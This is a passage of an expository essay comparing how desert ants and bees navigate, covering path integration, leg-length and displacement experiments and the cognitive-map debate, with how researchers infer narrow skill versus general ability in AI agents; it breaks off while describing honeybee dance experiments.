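# Narrow Skill and General Ability in Insect Navigation and AI Agents

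## Inferring ability from behaviour

Ants and bees find their way over long distances with very small brains. AI agents, which are AI models that act in several steps toward a goal and observe the results as they go, write software, browse the web and play games. People who study either kind of system face the same problem. When they see it do something difficult well, they readily conclude that it understands what it is doing or could do other difficult things. For example, a desert ant that has wandered far from its nest in search of food walks back in a nearly straight line. A person who did that on unfamiliar ground would probably have a good grasp of the terrain, but the ant may be using some other method.

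Observers of such feats often conflate three claims: that the system succeeds at this task under these conditions, that it has the underlying ability the task's designers wanted to test, and that it has general ability and would cope with quite different tasks. Addition, an example that Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use for a related purpose in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrates the differences. Suppose a program gets every sum on a test right. If it looks the answers up in a stored table, it succeeds on the test but cannot add, because it cannot answer a sum outside the table. If it follows a general procedure for adding, it has the ability, but that is no reason to think it could keep a firm's accounts or learn chess. Reliable success within a limited range of tasks is a narrow skill. Evidence of wider ability has to come from transfer, which is success on tasks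 that differ in structure from those a system trained on or evolved for.

For AI, the usual evidence is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a known standard of success that is the same for every system. An agent's score, however, reflects more than its model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent built on a language model as the model plus a harness, the software that builds the prompts, calls the tools, stores the notes and runs the loop of acting and observing. The harness therefore determines what the model sees, remembers and can use. In one case from the cooperative card game Hanabi, adding steps for explicit reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play. Anyone asking whether "the AI" can coordinate must therefore first specify whether they mean the model or the whole agent.

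### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish what a system does, its performance, from what it can do, its competence. Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in 1965 for language, where performance is what a speaker says or understands on a given occasion and competence is the knowledge of the language behind it. Native speakers of English sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. They make these mistakes because of limits of memory and attention, even though they know how the past tense works and how clauses fit together. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that research on machines needed the same distinction and mostly lacked it.

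Millière and Rathkopf define competence without using the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a machine. For them, competence is a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance is how close its behaviour comes to that standard in an experiment. "Underlying ability" is a plainer name for competence in this sense.

Behaviour can lead an observer to credit an ability that is absent, as when a student passes an exam by cheating, or to miss one that is present, as when a capable student panics and fails. Crediting a machine with human abilities on thin evidence is called anthropomorphism, and it risks the first error. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like vocabulary for language models was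 common and spreading. They describe anthropomorphism as an automatic response, even in people with advanced technical training.

Developmental psychologists are familiar with the other error, which is to conclude from poor performance that an ability is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Yet when experimenters show them a puppet show where an object floats unsupported, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface. Firestone interprets this to mean that they already expected the object to fall, and that poor motor control had hidden this. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only reflect the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim, in a human household. Nim learned some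 words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

Firestone drew three rules from such work for a "species-fair" comparison: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or, where neither is sensible, give each a version of the task that suits it. In one case, image-recognition networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled meaningless noise as, say, a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, their choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict, so at least part of the strangeness had come from restricting the answers to that list.

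Millière and Rathkopf call it anthropocentric bias to judge language models by human standards without justifying those standards. One form, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that failure on a test always means the ability is absent. They cite an experiment in which people beat language models on grammatical agreement in deeply nested sentences. The people were given instructions, training and feedback, but the models were given none. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, including on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human test. Likewise, a model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.

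An appeal to hidden obstacles could excuse any failure, so it needs a check. On Millière and Rathkopf's account, the supposed obstacle must actually lower performance and must be conceptually independent of the ability in question. People disagree about the second condition. Language models matched or beat average human scores on letter-string analogies (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?), but did much worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Giving a model that tool removes the obstacle, if it is one. But a critic who thinks that keeping track of positions is part of the analogy will not accept results obtained with the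 tool, so more scores will not settle the disagreement.

Evidence from inside a system can sometimes reveal an ability that its behaviour hides. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network as it learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. They found that it had formed a general circuit for the task while answers it had memorised earlier were still lowering its test scores. The scores recovered only after further training removed the memorised answers.

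The other form of the bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot be general. If a network adds by an unfamiliar procedure that works on new numbers, it can add. The concern with a successful system is that it may be using a surface strategy, which passes the test by relying on some incidental regularity in it. Finding out requires checking where the method fails, regardless of whether people use the same method.

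### Morgan's canon

Comparative psychology, the study of mind across species, has a well-known rule against the first error. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that nobody should explain an animal's act by a higher mental process if one lower on the scale of psychological evolution and development would fairly account for it. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate. Morgan had watched Tony improve gradually over many failed attempts, and trial and error was enough to explain the skill. A visitor who saw only the finished performance might have called it insight.

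The canon is useful mainly because it prompts researchers to look for a simpler explanation and then design an experiment that could distinguish it from the more complex one. It is less useful as a rule for choosing between explanations, because the simpler process is not always the likelier one. Morgan conceded this almost immediately, writing that "surely the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of truth." A scientist who always chooses the lower explanation will avoid attributing abilities that are absent but will overlook some that are real. *Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons* (2022), following the philosopher Elliott Sober, traces this bias in Morgan's own defence of the method. The abstract also notes that "higher" and "lower" are vague. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* sensibly proposes using simplicity to generate hypotheses but not to select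 among them.

Ranking processes as higher or lower becomes doubtful with AI. A general procedure can be much more compact than rote memory, which sounds like the lower process. A table of every sum of two numbers below a million would need a trillion entries, whereas the procedure for carrying digits fits in a few lines, so a system under pressure to be compact may well end up with the procedure. Sober's advice, which Millière and Rathkopf adopt, was that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", meaning that researchers should test for both the higher and the lower process and presume neither.

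### Generality as efficient learning

Even if the tests are fair and the underlying ability is there, counting the tasks a system does well may not show how general its ability is. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that such a count measures only skill, which developers can increase without making the system more general.

Developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge, which Chollet calls priors. In the 1970s the psychologist Allen Newell and others expected that a machine good at chess would need planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, since human players use all of these. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them, and what its builders had learned was useful only for similar board games. Developers can also produce skill through practice. A program could store every situation it has met together with a good response, and handle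 a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With unlimited recordings it could master any video game, but it would be no better than before at anything unlike its recordings. Chollet judged that the deep-learning systems of 2019 were close to this. That judgement is specific to the systems of that time, but the argument about what skill proves does not depend on it.

People infer general ability from skill because the inference works for other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using faculties that could also be used to learn many other things. A machine may have acquired the same skill without using such faculties.

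Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has encountered. The formal version separates the learner from the programs it produces. During training, a task presents situations, a program responds, and a scoring rule returns a score and feedback, which the learner uses to make a better program. After training, the last program faces new situations without the learner, and its score on them is its skill. The learner's intelligence depends on how much skill it achieved relative to its prior knowledge and practice. If two learners have similar priors and similar practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

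The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. One system might do a hundred tasks after heavy training on each, while another does ten unfamiliar tasks after a few minutes with each. The first does more tasks, but the second could easily score higher on Chollet's measure. A longer list of tasks does not fix the count if developers know the list beforehand, because they can prepare for every item. Chollet wants tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system, and built a benchmark on that principle. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts agents into games they have not seen.

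Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning but does not claim that this is the only valid definition. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, report that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence has relied on an older notion, the ability to use information to reach diverse goals under various conditions, and they question whether AI systems need general intelligence at all. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. Efficiency is also hard to calculate for a model trained on an enormous body of text, because it depends on the amount of relevant experience, for which nobody has a good figure. Chollet grants that skill at chess is the right thing to measure for someone who only wants a chess machine.

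### What insects add

A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, according to figures compiled by AI Impacts. An ant has about 250,000 neurons and a human being 86 billion. Because insect brains are so small, neuroscientists can trace particular circuits and check a proposed mechanism against the wiring. Biologists have also spent decades testing insect navigation by moving animals, landmarks and food to see what makes it fail. Few AI agents have been studied as closely. Van Duijn and colleagues sort evidence into what a system does, what information it encodes and whether it uses that information. They find that almost all the evidence for agents studied in interaction is of the first kind, behavioural.

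Ants and language models share almost no tasks, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Meertens and colleagues describe the same problem with crows and octopuses, whose bodies, social lives and dangers differ so much that no single test would be fair to both. They propose predicting each system's performance within its own domain, then comparing systems by their abilities. For insects and AI agents, the sensible comparison is how each succeeds and fails when an experimenter changes the conditions.

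The classic warning against reading too much into complex behaviour comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he described an ant whose path across a beach twists too much for any simple formula to capture. Simon attributed this to "a complexity in the surface of the beach" and not to anything in the ant. A simple rule for getting round obstacles produces a complicated track on complicated ground. Similarly, a well-arranged harness and environment can make an AI agent's simple policy look clever.

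Simon was nonetheless wrong about how simple ants are. In *We've Been Looking at Ant Intelligence the Wrong Way*, Antoine Wystrach, a biologist who studies ant navigation, describes how researchers started with the simplest explanation and repeatedly had to add to it. Ants use many cues, including the sun, polarised light, visual panoramas, odours, wind, slope and a count of their own steps, and process them in separate modules that interact. For example, lost ants will backtrack along the direction they have just been travelling, but only if they saw the nest's surroundings shortly before getting lost. According to Wystrach, this system is much more complex than a rule for getting round pebbles, but it does not amount to a unified map of the world.

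The comparison is limited in every case because insect skills come largely from evolution, although ants and bees also learn a great deal as individuals, while AI skills come from training. In Chollet's scheme, the algorithm that trains a network is the learner and the trained network is its product. Likewise, an ant's inherited machinery for homing is a product of natural selection and is little evidence of how fast an ant can learn. Novelty also means different things in the two cases. Evolution can adapt a species only to features of the world that stay stable over long periods, so an experimenter who puts an ant in a new apparatus can be fairly confident that neither the ant nor its ancestors have met anything like it. A model's training data, however, may contain last year's test questions and their answers.

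## How a desert ant finds its nest

*Cataglyphis fortis*, a desert ant closely studied for its homing, lives on the salt pans of North Africa, where the ground is flat and has almost no landmarks. A forager leaves its nest, wanders for a hundred metres or more until it finds a dead insect, and carries it home in a nearly straight line without following a scent trail. If an experimenter catches the ant at the food and releases it on unfamiliar ground, it walks in the compass direction that would have led home from the food, covers about the right distance, and starts searching for the nest. The ant must therefore carry with it whatever guides it home.

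A desert ant keeps a running record of its direction and distance from the nest by adding up its own movements. Biologists call this path integration, and they call the direction and distance back to the starting point the home vector.

### Direction and distance

The ant takes its direction mainly from the sun's position and the polarisation of skylight, which is the direction in which the light waves vibrate. Because air scatters sunlight, these directions form a regular pattern around the sun, and the ant can find its direction from a patch of clear sky even when the sun is hidden. Ants detect this pattern, which people cannot see, with ultraviolet receptors in the upper part of each eye, according to a review of ant navigation, *How to Navigate in Different Environments and Situations* (Freas and Schultheiss, 2018). *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* (Ronacher, 2020) reports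 that ants leave out of their record any stretch of path they walk without a view of the sky.

The ant measures distance by its strides and by visual flow, the movement of the ground across the lower part of its eyes as it walks. Counting strides would not be enough, because an ant takes longer strides when it runs faster. Seidl and Wehner (2008), in *Walking on inclines*, filmed desert ants whose steps averaged about 10 mm, and estimated that speeding up by a tenth of a metre per second adds nearly 3 mm to each step. The ant has to combine the number of strides with their length, so biologists now prefer the term "stride integrator" to "step counter". Seidl and Wehner suspected that the ant senses stride length from the forces on its legs, but they did not establish this.

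The ant also allows for hills when it measures distance. Ronacher describes ants that walked 10 m over a row of artificial hills to a feeder 6 m away horizontally. On flat ground, they then looked for the nest after 5 m or less, even when experimenters had shaved or immobilised the hair sensors that might register slope. The ants had evidently recorded something close to the horizontal distance, though as of 2020 nobody knew how they measured the slope.

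### Adding up the journey

Treat each short stretch of the walk as a distance d in a direction θ, measured clockwise from north. After n stretches, the ant's position relative to the nest is:

x (metres east) = d₁ sin θ₁ + d₂ sin θ₂ + … + dₙ sin θₙ

y (metres north) = d₁ cos θ₁ + d₂ cos θ₂ + … + dₙ cos θₙ

The home vector is the same position with the signs reversed, (−x, −y), and its length is √(x² + y²).

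Suppose an ant walks 30 m east and then 40 m north. Its position is (30, 40), so its home vector is (−30, −40). The vector's length is √(900 + 1600) = 50 m, and its direction is about 37° west of due south. The ant can walk 50 m straight home instead of retracing its 70 m path. It keeps updating the vector as it walks, and when the vector reaches zero, the ant should be at the nest.

Suppose an experimenter picks up this ant before it starts for home and carries it 20 m east in a covered tube, so that it registers no movement. It is now at (50, 40), but its home vector is still (−30, −40). It walks 50 m and arrives at (20, 0), which is 20 m east of the nest. The length of the outward trip makes no difference. If the ant adds up its path correctly, it will miss the nest by exactly the distance and direction the experimenter carried it. An animal using landmarks or the smell of the nest would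 not be expected to make that mistake, so displacement is the standard test for path integration.

Real ants only approximate the sum. Grah, Wehner and Ronacher (2007) point out in *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* that the ants' path integration has systematic errors and that uncertainty about the goal grows with the distance walked. The method also requires little memory, because the ant updates the total with each new stretch of its route and can then forget the details.

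An ant keeps a copy of the vector after it gets home and uses it in reverse to return to the same food. *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants* (Collett, Collett and Wehner) describes this as comparing the current running total with a remembered one, which is essentially vector subtraction. The ant walks until the difference is zero. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that ants can recall a food vector days later and can store more than one, which matters for whether they can take novel shortcuts.

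### Stilts and stumps

Researchers had proposed that an ant might measure distance by the energy it uses, the time it walks, visual flow or its strides. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf distinguished between these possibilities by changing the length of the ants' legs.

The researchers trained ants to walk from the nest to a feeder along a straight channel 10 m long. The walls were plain grey and the sand on the floor was too fine for an ant to see the grains, which kept visual flow to a minimum. At the feeder, they caught ants that had walked out on normal legs. They glued pig bristles to the legs of one group to make stilts, cut the legs of a second group short to make stumps, and left a third group unaltered. They gave each ant food to carry, which motivates an ant to go home, and let it walk back along a parallel test channel. They noted where it stopped running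 steadily and began to pace to and fro, and took the median of its first six turning points as the place where it expected to find the nest.

| Group (25 ants each) | First return, just after the change | Later return, after walking out on the changed legs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal legs | 10.20 m | not applicable |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

An ant that takes as many strides home as it took on the way out will go too far if its legs are lengthened before the return, and stop short if they are shortened. The ants did this on their first return. The researchers then put them back in the nest and tested them again when they next came to the feeder. This time the ants had walked out on their stilts or stumps, so their strides were the same length in both directions, and the error disappeared. This result also rules out the possibility that the ants with cut legs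 had stopped short because they were too badly injured to go farther.

The distances are also evidence that the ants do not measure distance by timing their walk. Normal ants ran at about 0.31 m per second and ants on stilts at 0.29, so an ant on stilts that timed its walk would have stopped a little after 9 m. The results from ants on stumps could not have ruled out timing on their own, because those ants moved at 0.14 m per second and timing would have led them to stop at about 4.5 m, not far from where they did stop. Energy use was already an unlikely measure, because ants carrying heavy loads judge distance correctly.

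Visual flow is harder to rule out, because it predicts errors in the same direction as stride length does. Stilts raise the eyes, so the ground appears to pass more slowly, and an ant relying on flow should walk farther. But an earlier experiment had shown that flow normally contributes little. Ants trained at 10 m walked 11.24 m, whereas they would have walked 26 m if they had relied on flow alone, so flow contributed less than 8%.

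The errors were roughly the size a stride integrator would produce. Wittlinger's team later used high-speed film of other ants to work out how much the operations changed stride length. The changes should have produced an overshoot of about 32% and an undershoot of about 28%, but the actual errors were 50% and 44%. Visual flow would increase both errors, but a contribution of 8% looks too small to explain the difference. Ronacher nonetheless considers the case for a stride integrator convincing, and it is hard to see what else would produce a 50% overshoot in ants walking slightly slower than normal.

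### How a brain could hold the vector

An ant's brain has to store the home vector and update it as the ant walks. The leading candidate for where this happens is the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain that receives signals from the sky compass. The evidence consists of computer models and recordings from neurons, and most of it comes from insects other than ants.

Recordings have shown how some insects represent the direction they are facing. In locusts and in *Megalopta*, a genus of bees, neurons that respond to different angles of polarised light are arranged in order along one part of the central complex. Freas and Schultheiss also review work on fruit flies, in which connected neurons behave as a ring. A patch of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. Other neurons in *Megalopta* signal speed. Voegeli and colleagues cite more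 recent studies of how the fly brain converts movement relative to the body into a direction of travel relative to the world.

An animal with signals for direction and speed needs only a way to accumulate them. In a model of the bee brain that Stone and colleagues published in 2017, a set of cells does this. In a simplified version, each cell has a preferred direction and adds up the part of the animal's movement that lies in that direction. For the ant that walked 30 m east and 40 m north, the cell for north would hold 40, the cell for east 30 and the cell for north-east about 49.5. The cells for the opposite directions would hold the same numbers with a minus sign, which a neuron could represent as activity below some resting level. Plotted around the compass, the totals form a smooth wave. The position of its peak gives the ant's direction from the nest, and the height of the peak gives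 the distance. The circuit compares this stored pattern with the animal's current heading and turns the animal towards home.

The accumulating store and the comparison that steers the animal come from the model. In 2018, the ant central complex was known to have nearly the same anatomy as that of other insects, and Freas and Schultheiss thought it probably worked similarly. It was unclear how an ant's neurons encode speed, and recording from living ants was still very difficult. The recordings and the model together make it plausible that ants do the sum in this structure, but the claim that they do it this way is inferred from other species.

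### Released at the nest entrance

If an ant is following a running total, an experimenter should be able to make it walk away from its own nest. Markus Knaden and Rüdiger Wehner did this in 2006. They trained ants to visit a feeder 8 m south of the nest, caught them there before they could start back, and put them down less than 2 cm from the entrance, where the smell of the nest was present and nestmates were running in and out.

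All 15 ants ran north, away from the nest, and began to search about 8.1 m from it. One of them stumbled into the entrance, but it hurried out again and ran off like the rest. Someone had carried the ants 8 m north, so the arithmetic above predicts that they would miss the nest by 8 m in that direction.

The researchers then tested what resets the home vector to zero. They kept ants from the feeder in small mesh cages in the entrance hole for five minutes, in the dark, where the ants could touch the walls and their nestmates with their antennae. On release, 4 of the 20 ants entered the nest and the other 16 ran away from it as before. The researchers kept another 20 ants under an upturned jar over the entrance until they went right inside. Seventeen of these came out again within six hours and headed south towards the feeder. Their home vector had returned to zero, and they had started a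 new trip using the remembered food vector. To check whether the ants had instead recognised the route, the researchers repeated the test with a small turntable around the nest entrance. It hid all landmarks, and they rotated it by 180° before the ants emerged. The ants still chose the compass direction of the feeder.

Freas and Schultheiss describe evidence that the ants respond to signs of their nest, but only at the right point in the journey, so a person who saw only the first release might wrongly conclude that they could not recognise it. *Cataglyphis fortis* follows the plume of carbon dioxide from a nest only when its home vector is close to zero. Since every nest gives off carbon dioxide, this probably stops ants from walking into other colonies, where they would be in danger. The rule works well when an ant walks home, because its vector is close to zero by the time it arrives,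 but it fails when the ant reaches the entrance by some other means.

### Open-jaw training

The nest-entrance experiment gave the ants one chance, and they might do better with practice. A second kind of experiment, open-jaw training, gave them a lot of practice. In this training, the ant arrives at one place and sets off for home from another, like a traveller with an open-jaw airline ticket, who flies into one city and out of another.

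Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues (2002), in *Calibration processes in desert ant navigation*, put a feeder 5 m south of a nest. Every time an ant reached the feeder, they carried it 7.5 m east in a covered tube and let it walk home. The nest was then 9 m away, 56° west of north. As expected, on their first trip the ants walked 5 m north, as if nobody had moved them, which left them 7.5 m east of the nest. They then found it by searching. Because the displacement was the same every time, an ant that could learn the actual direction of home from the release point could soon have walked straight to the nest.

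The ants never learned to walk directly to the nest. Each ant made between 18 and 55 trips in a day, and the straight part of its walk home shifted by an average of 9.6° towards the nest. The shift reached that size within about four trips and did not change over dozens more. On the eighteenth trip, the ants still walked an average of 37.2 m to cover the 9 m.

After a single displacement, the ants learned to search more on the side where the nest was, which shortened the trip considerably. Their searches still leaned the same way when researchers tested them on distant ground, so they were not just responding to some feature near the nest. After the ants had walked home normally from the feeder once or twice, their searches became symmetrical again.

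The ants apparently could not store one vector for the way out and an unrelated one for the way back. When the home vector shifted by a few degrees, the next outward trip shifted by the same amount, so the two remained exact opposites. In an earlier experiment that points to the same limit, Collett and colleagues displaced ants in a similar way but made them walk directly home from the release point through a channel, giving them ample opportunity to learn the direct course. When the ants could later choose freely, they took a direction between the trained way home and the reverse of the way out.

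The result may not hold in other habitats or for other species. The salt pan had almost no landmarks. Elsewhere, ants might learn such a route with the help of view memory, the stored scenes that tell many ants which way to go. Species also differ. Freas and Schultheiss report that the Australian desert ant *Melophorus bagoti* adjusts its home vector less as the mismatch grows. At 45° the recent way home dominates, and at 180° there is no adjustment.

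### Robustness and flexibility

Despite these failures, the ant copes with many disturbances in its own habitat. Ronacher lists several that leave its sense of distance largely intact, including heavy loads, walking backwards and even the loss of one or two legs.

A desert ant can get the same information in several ways. Besides the sun and polarised light, it can use the wind and the earth's magnetic field to find its direction, according to Voegeli and colleagues. An ant dragging a large piece of food backwards cannot compare the scene in front of it with remembered views. Freas and Schultheiss describe how such ants briefly drop the food, turn to look, and then continue backwards, using the sky to hold the course they have just checked.

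If an ant reaches the end of its home vector and the nest is not there, it begins a systematic search, looping around the place where it expected the nest and going gradually farther out. It adapts this search to its likely error. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* relates the search pattern to the length of the foraging trip, since errors in direction and distance grow as the ant goes farther. Without this back-up, a small error in path integration would strand the ant, because the nest entrance is a tiny hole.

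A desert ant can judge the distance home by its strides alone if it has no visual flow for the whole trip, but it starts searching for the nest too early if it loses visual flow halfway. Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer (2018), in *Two distance memories in desert ants*, tested this by painting over the lower halves of ants' eyes to block visual flow. On a 10 m trip, ants that wore the paint both ways searched for the nest at 11.3 m, about as accurately as ants without it. Ants that wore the paint only on the way back searched at 5.7 m. When the researchers removed the paint after an ant had first turned round, it went on walking in the direction of home. They conclude that the ant has separate distance memories for strides and visual flow, and that the two interact to determine how far it walks.

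Robustness here means continued success under the kinds of variation that a system's design, whether evolved or trained, already allows for. Flexibility means success under new conditions that the existing method does not cover, so the system has to work out a different way to reach its goal. The ant's treatment of hills shows how different the two can be. Ants correct their distances for slopes very well, but they keep no record of height. Grah and colleagues tested this by releasing ants on a raised platform, so that they had to walk 1.5 m down before continuing home along the flat. Where the nest should have been, there was a ramp going up. Ants that kept track of height would have climbed it to make up for the descent, but these ants climbed no higher than ants that had started on the level.

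The strangeness of a disturbance does not show whether an ant that copes with it is robust or flexible. No ant had ever walked on pig bristles, yet the ants on stilts measured the distance correctly on their second trip. They did not need to learn to use their new legs, because path integration works with strides of any length as long as they are the same on the way out and the way back. An observer who saw only the second trip could mistake this for learning. The open-jaw displacement is much less strange. Wehner and colleagues designed it to resemble the wind blowing an ant off course, a real hazard on the salt pans. But it breaks the assumption that the way home is the reverse of the way out, and the ants did not replace that assumption in over 50 trips.

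## New routes in ants and bees, and the dispute over mental maps

In the open-jaw experiments, desert ants never learned the direct way home from the place where the researchers released them. But ants and bees sometimes take novel shortcuts, direct routes they have never travelled between places they know. Many researchers have regarded such shortcuts as the sign of a cognitive map, a single representation of how places lie relative to one another that lets an animal work out a route between any two of them. Biologists have argued for decades over whether insects have such a map.

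### From Tolman's rats to insects

The American psychologist Edward Tolman proposed the cognitive map in 1948 to explain how rats find their way. Behaviourists, who then dominated American psychology, explained behaviour as learned responses to stimuli. But a rat that had learned only which way to turn at each point in a maze would have no response ready for a route it had never run. A rat that took a new, direct route seemed to have combined what it had learned into what Tolman called a "tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment" (quoted in Cruse and Wehner, 2011, *No Need for a Cognitive Map*). The idea gained support in the 1970s, when John O'Keefe discovered place cells, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that are active when the animal is in a particular place. According to *Navigation outside of the box* (Jacobs and Menzel, 2014), neuroscientists have since built on the cognitive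 map, while researchers who study behaviour still dispute it even for laboratory rats.

An animal that takes a shortcut is not simply repeating a route, but it could have found the new route without a map. The review *Navigating space and the developing mind* credits Tolman with moving the field beyond behaviourism, but points out that his rats' shortcuts did not strictly prove his hypothesis. A desert ant that walks straight home after a winding search is also taking a new route, and path integration is enough to explain it. Shortcuts between two places away from the nest are harder to explain, and the argument about insects has centred on these.

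The two leading figures in that argument, Rüdiger Wehner and Randolf Menzel, trained at the same time under the same mentor. In 1990 they agreed that neither ants nor honeybees have a cognitive map (Dhein 2023, *The cognitive map debate in insects*). Menzel later changed his mind about honeybees. He and his colleagues now hold that a bee combines its memories of the landscape into one map-like representation, which it uses to decide where to go. Wehner and his colleagues hold that the memories stay in separate processes, each tied to a particular task, and that the insect combines only the outputs of these processes when it sets its direction.

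Dhein finds that the two groups largely agree about what a cognitive map would be, and argues that the dispute has lasted so long because they differ in their aims, methods and preferred animals. Wehner worked mainly on ants and Menzel on bees. The animals themselves may also differ. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, argues that a flying bee sees the layout of fields, roads and rivers from above, whereas a walking ant gets only partial views from the ground. If so, a finding about ants does not automatically apply to bees.

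### Two feeders on the salt pan

Voegeli and colleagues tested whether desert ants could take a shortcut between two feeders using only path integration. They did the fieldwork in Tunisia in 2005 but did not publish it in full until December 2024. Two channels led away from the nest at 45° to each other, with feeder A 4.5 m along one and feeder B 5.7 m along the other. The walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky for the ants to steer by. Each ant made four trips to A, four to B and then two more to A.

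For the test, the researchers removed the feeders and let the ant walk out towards A again. There they opened a new channel, which ran to both sides at right angles to the first, and recorded where the ant made its first ten turns. Of the 60 ants, 40 first turned back on the side where B had been. If ants chose sides at random, a split at least that uneven would occur a little over 1% of the time. The 17 control ants, which knew only feeder A, split 8 to 9 between the two sides.

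A third of the trained ants thus first turned to the wrong side, but the ants began by searching around A, where they had last found food. Their searches then spread increasingly towards B, while the control ants' searches stayed symmetrical. The bias appeared whether B was to the left or right of A.

The route from A to B is the difference between two vectors. Let the channel to A run due north, with B to the right of it. Measured in metres east and north of the nest, the feeders are at:

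A = (0, 4.5)

B = (5.7 sin 45°, 5.7 cos 45°) ≈ (4.03, 4.03)

B − A ≈ (4.03, −0.47)

The shortcut is therefore about 4.1 m long and runs almost due east.

An ant can find this route with the same procedure it uses to walk to B from the nest. It recalls the vector for B and walks until its running total matches. From the nest, the total starts at zero. At A, it already stands at (0, 4.5) because the ant has just walked there, so the ant will go 4.03 m east and 0.47 m south. The shortcut requires no further ability, such as subtracting its memory of A from its memory of B. An animal that could do that subtraction for any two places would have much of what a map provides.

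Voegeli and colleagues favour this explanation. They suggest that the memory of A carries less weight as the ant keeps failing to find food there, until the memory of B guides the ant instead. They think it less likely that the ant subtracts one stored vector from another and ignores its running total, because the ant keeps updating that total until it is back inside its nest.

The ants' mistakes provide better evidence about the mechanism than the number that turned the right way. An ant that sees only a strip of sky misreads its compass by an amount that depends on the direction of the channel and the time of day. Researchers had measured these errors years earlier, so Voegeli and colleagues could calculate how far apart the feeders should have seemed to each ant. With B on the left, the predicted distance was 2.3 m for an ant tested at about 12:15 and 5.6 m for one tested at about 14:15.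 They then grouped the ants by whether they should have underestimated or overestimated the distance. In both groups, and with B on either side, the searches peaked closer to B's predicted position than to its true position.

Ants that had smelled where B used to be would have searched at its true position, so the errors link the shortcut to the ants' compass. An ant that built a map from the same faulty compass readings would have put B in the same wrong place, so the errors do not rule out a map. The experiment established that an insect can take a novel shortcut by path integration alone, which Voegeli and colleagues say had not been shown in any insect before. A shortcut of this kind therefore does not prove that an insect has a map.

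### Map-like behaviour from separate memories

Cruse and Wehner built a simulated insect to find out how much it could do without a map. Its artificial neural network keeps a running total of the current trip and stores a vector for each food source. It also has memories for landmarks at the nest, at each food source and along the routes between them. Each landmark memory supplies a direction of travel when the insect is near that landmark. No memory has access to the contents of another.

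Two mechanisms determine which memory controls steering. The first is a set of "motivation" units arranged in opposing pairs, such as outbound and inbound, or source A and source B. An active unit suppresses its opposite, and a memory can affect steering only when the units it belongs to are active. The second is competition among the memories that remain available, in which one normally prevails clearly. A familiar landmark overrides path integration.

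In one simulation, the insect walked to source A and found no food. Activity in the unit for A fell and activity in the unit for B rose, which made the vector for B available. The insect then took a new shortcut straight from A to B, even though no part of the network computes shortcuts. After finding food at B, it switched to the inbound state and went home.

Wehner already knew how real ants behaved in the two-feeder experiment, which the paper cites as an unpublished result, so the simulation was not an independent prediction. The network also does not learn, so Cruse and Wehner switched its memories on and off by hand to represent what an insect had learned. The simulation therefore shows that separate memories are enough to produce this behaviour, but it is not evidence that insect brains work this way.

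Cruse and Wehner also proposed an experiment that could distinguish their network from a map. An experimenter would catch the animal as it left the nest and carry it to A, so its running total would still be zero. The table applies their reasoning to the feeder positions above, on open ground.

| How the animal reaches A | Prediction if it uses its running total and its memory of B | Prediction if it recognises A and knows where A is |
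|---|---|---|
| It walks there from the nest | Goes 4.1 m, straight to B | Goes 4.1 m, straight to B |
| An experimenter carries it from the nest | Goes 5.7 m in the direction from the nest to B, and ends up 4.5 m from B | Goes 4.1 m, straight to B |

Voegeli and colleagues mention preliminary, unpublished experiments of this kind in which desert ants did not take the shortcut. They thought nobody had yet done a well-controlled version of the experiment in either ants or bees.

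### Shortcuts and detours in flight

A honeybee can learn where food is by finding it or by following another bee's waggle dance. A returning forager performs this dance in the hive, and it signals the direction and distance of the food. Menzel's group used the dance to give bees two destinations. They trained bees to fly to a feeding site and closed it for two or three days. The bees then followed dances for a different site, and the researchers tracked them with harmonic radar, which detects a small transponder on the bee's back.

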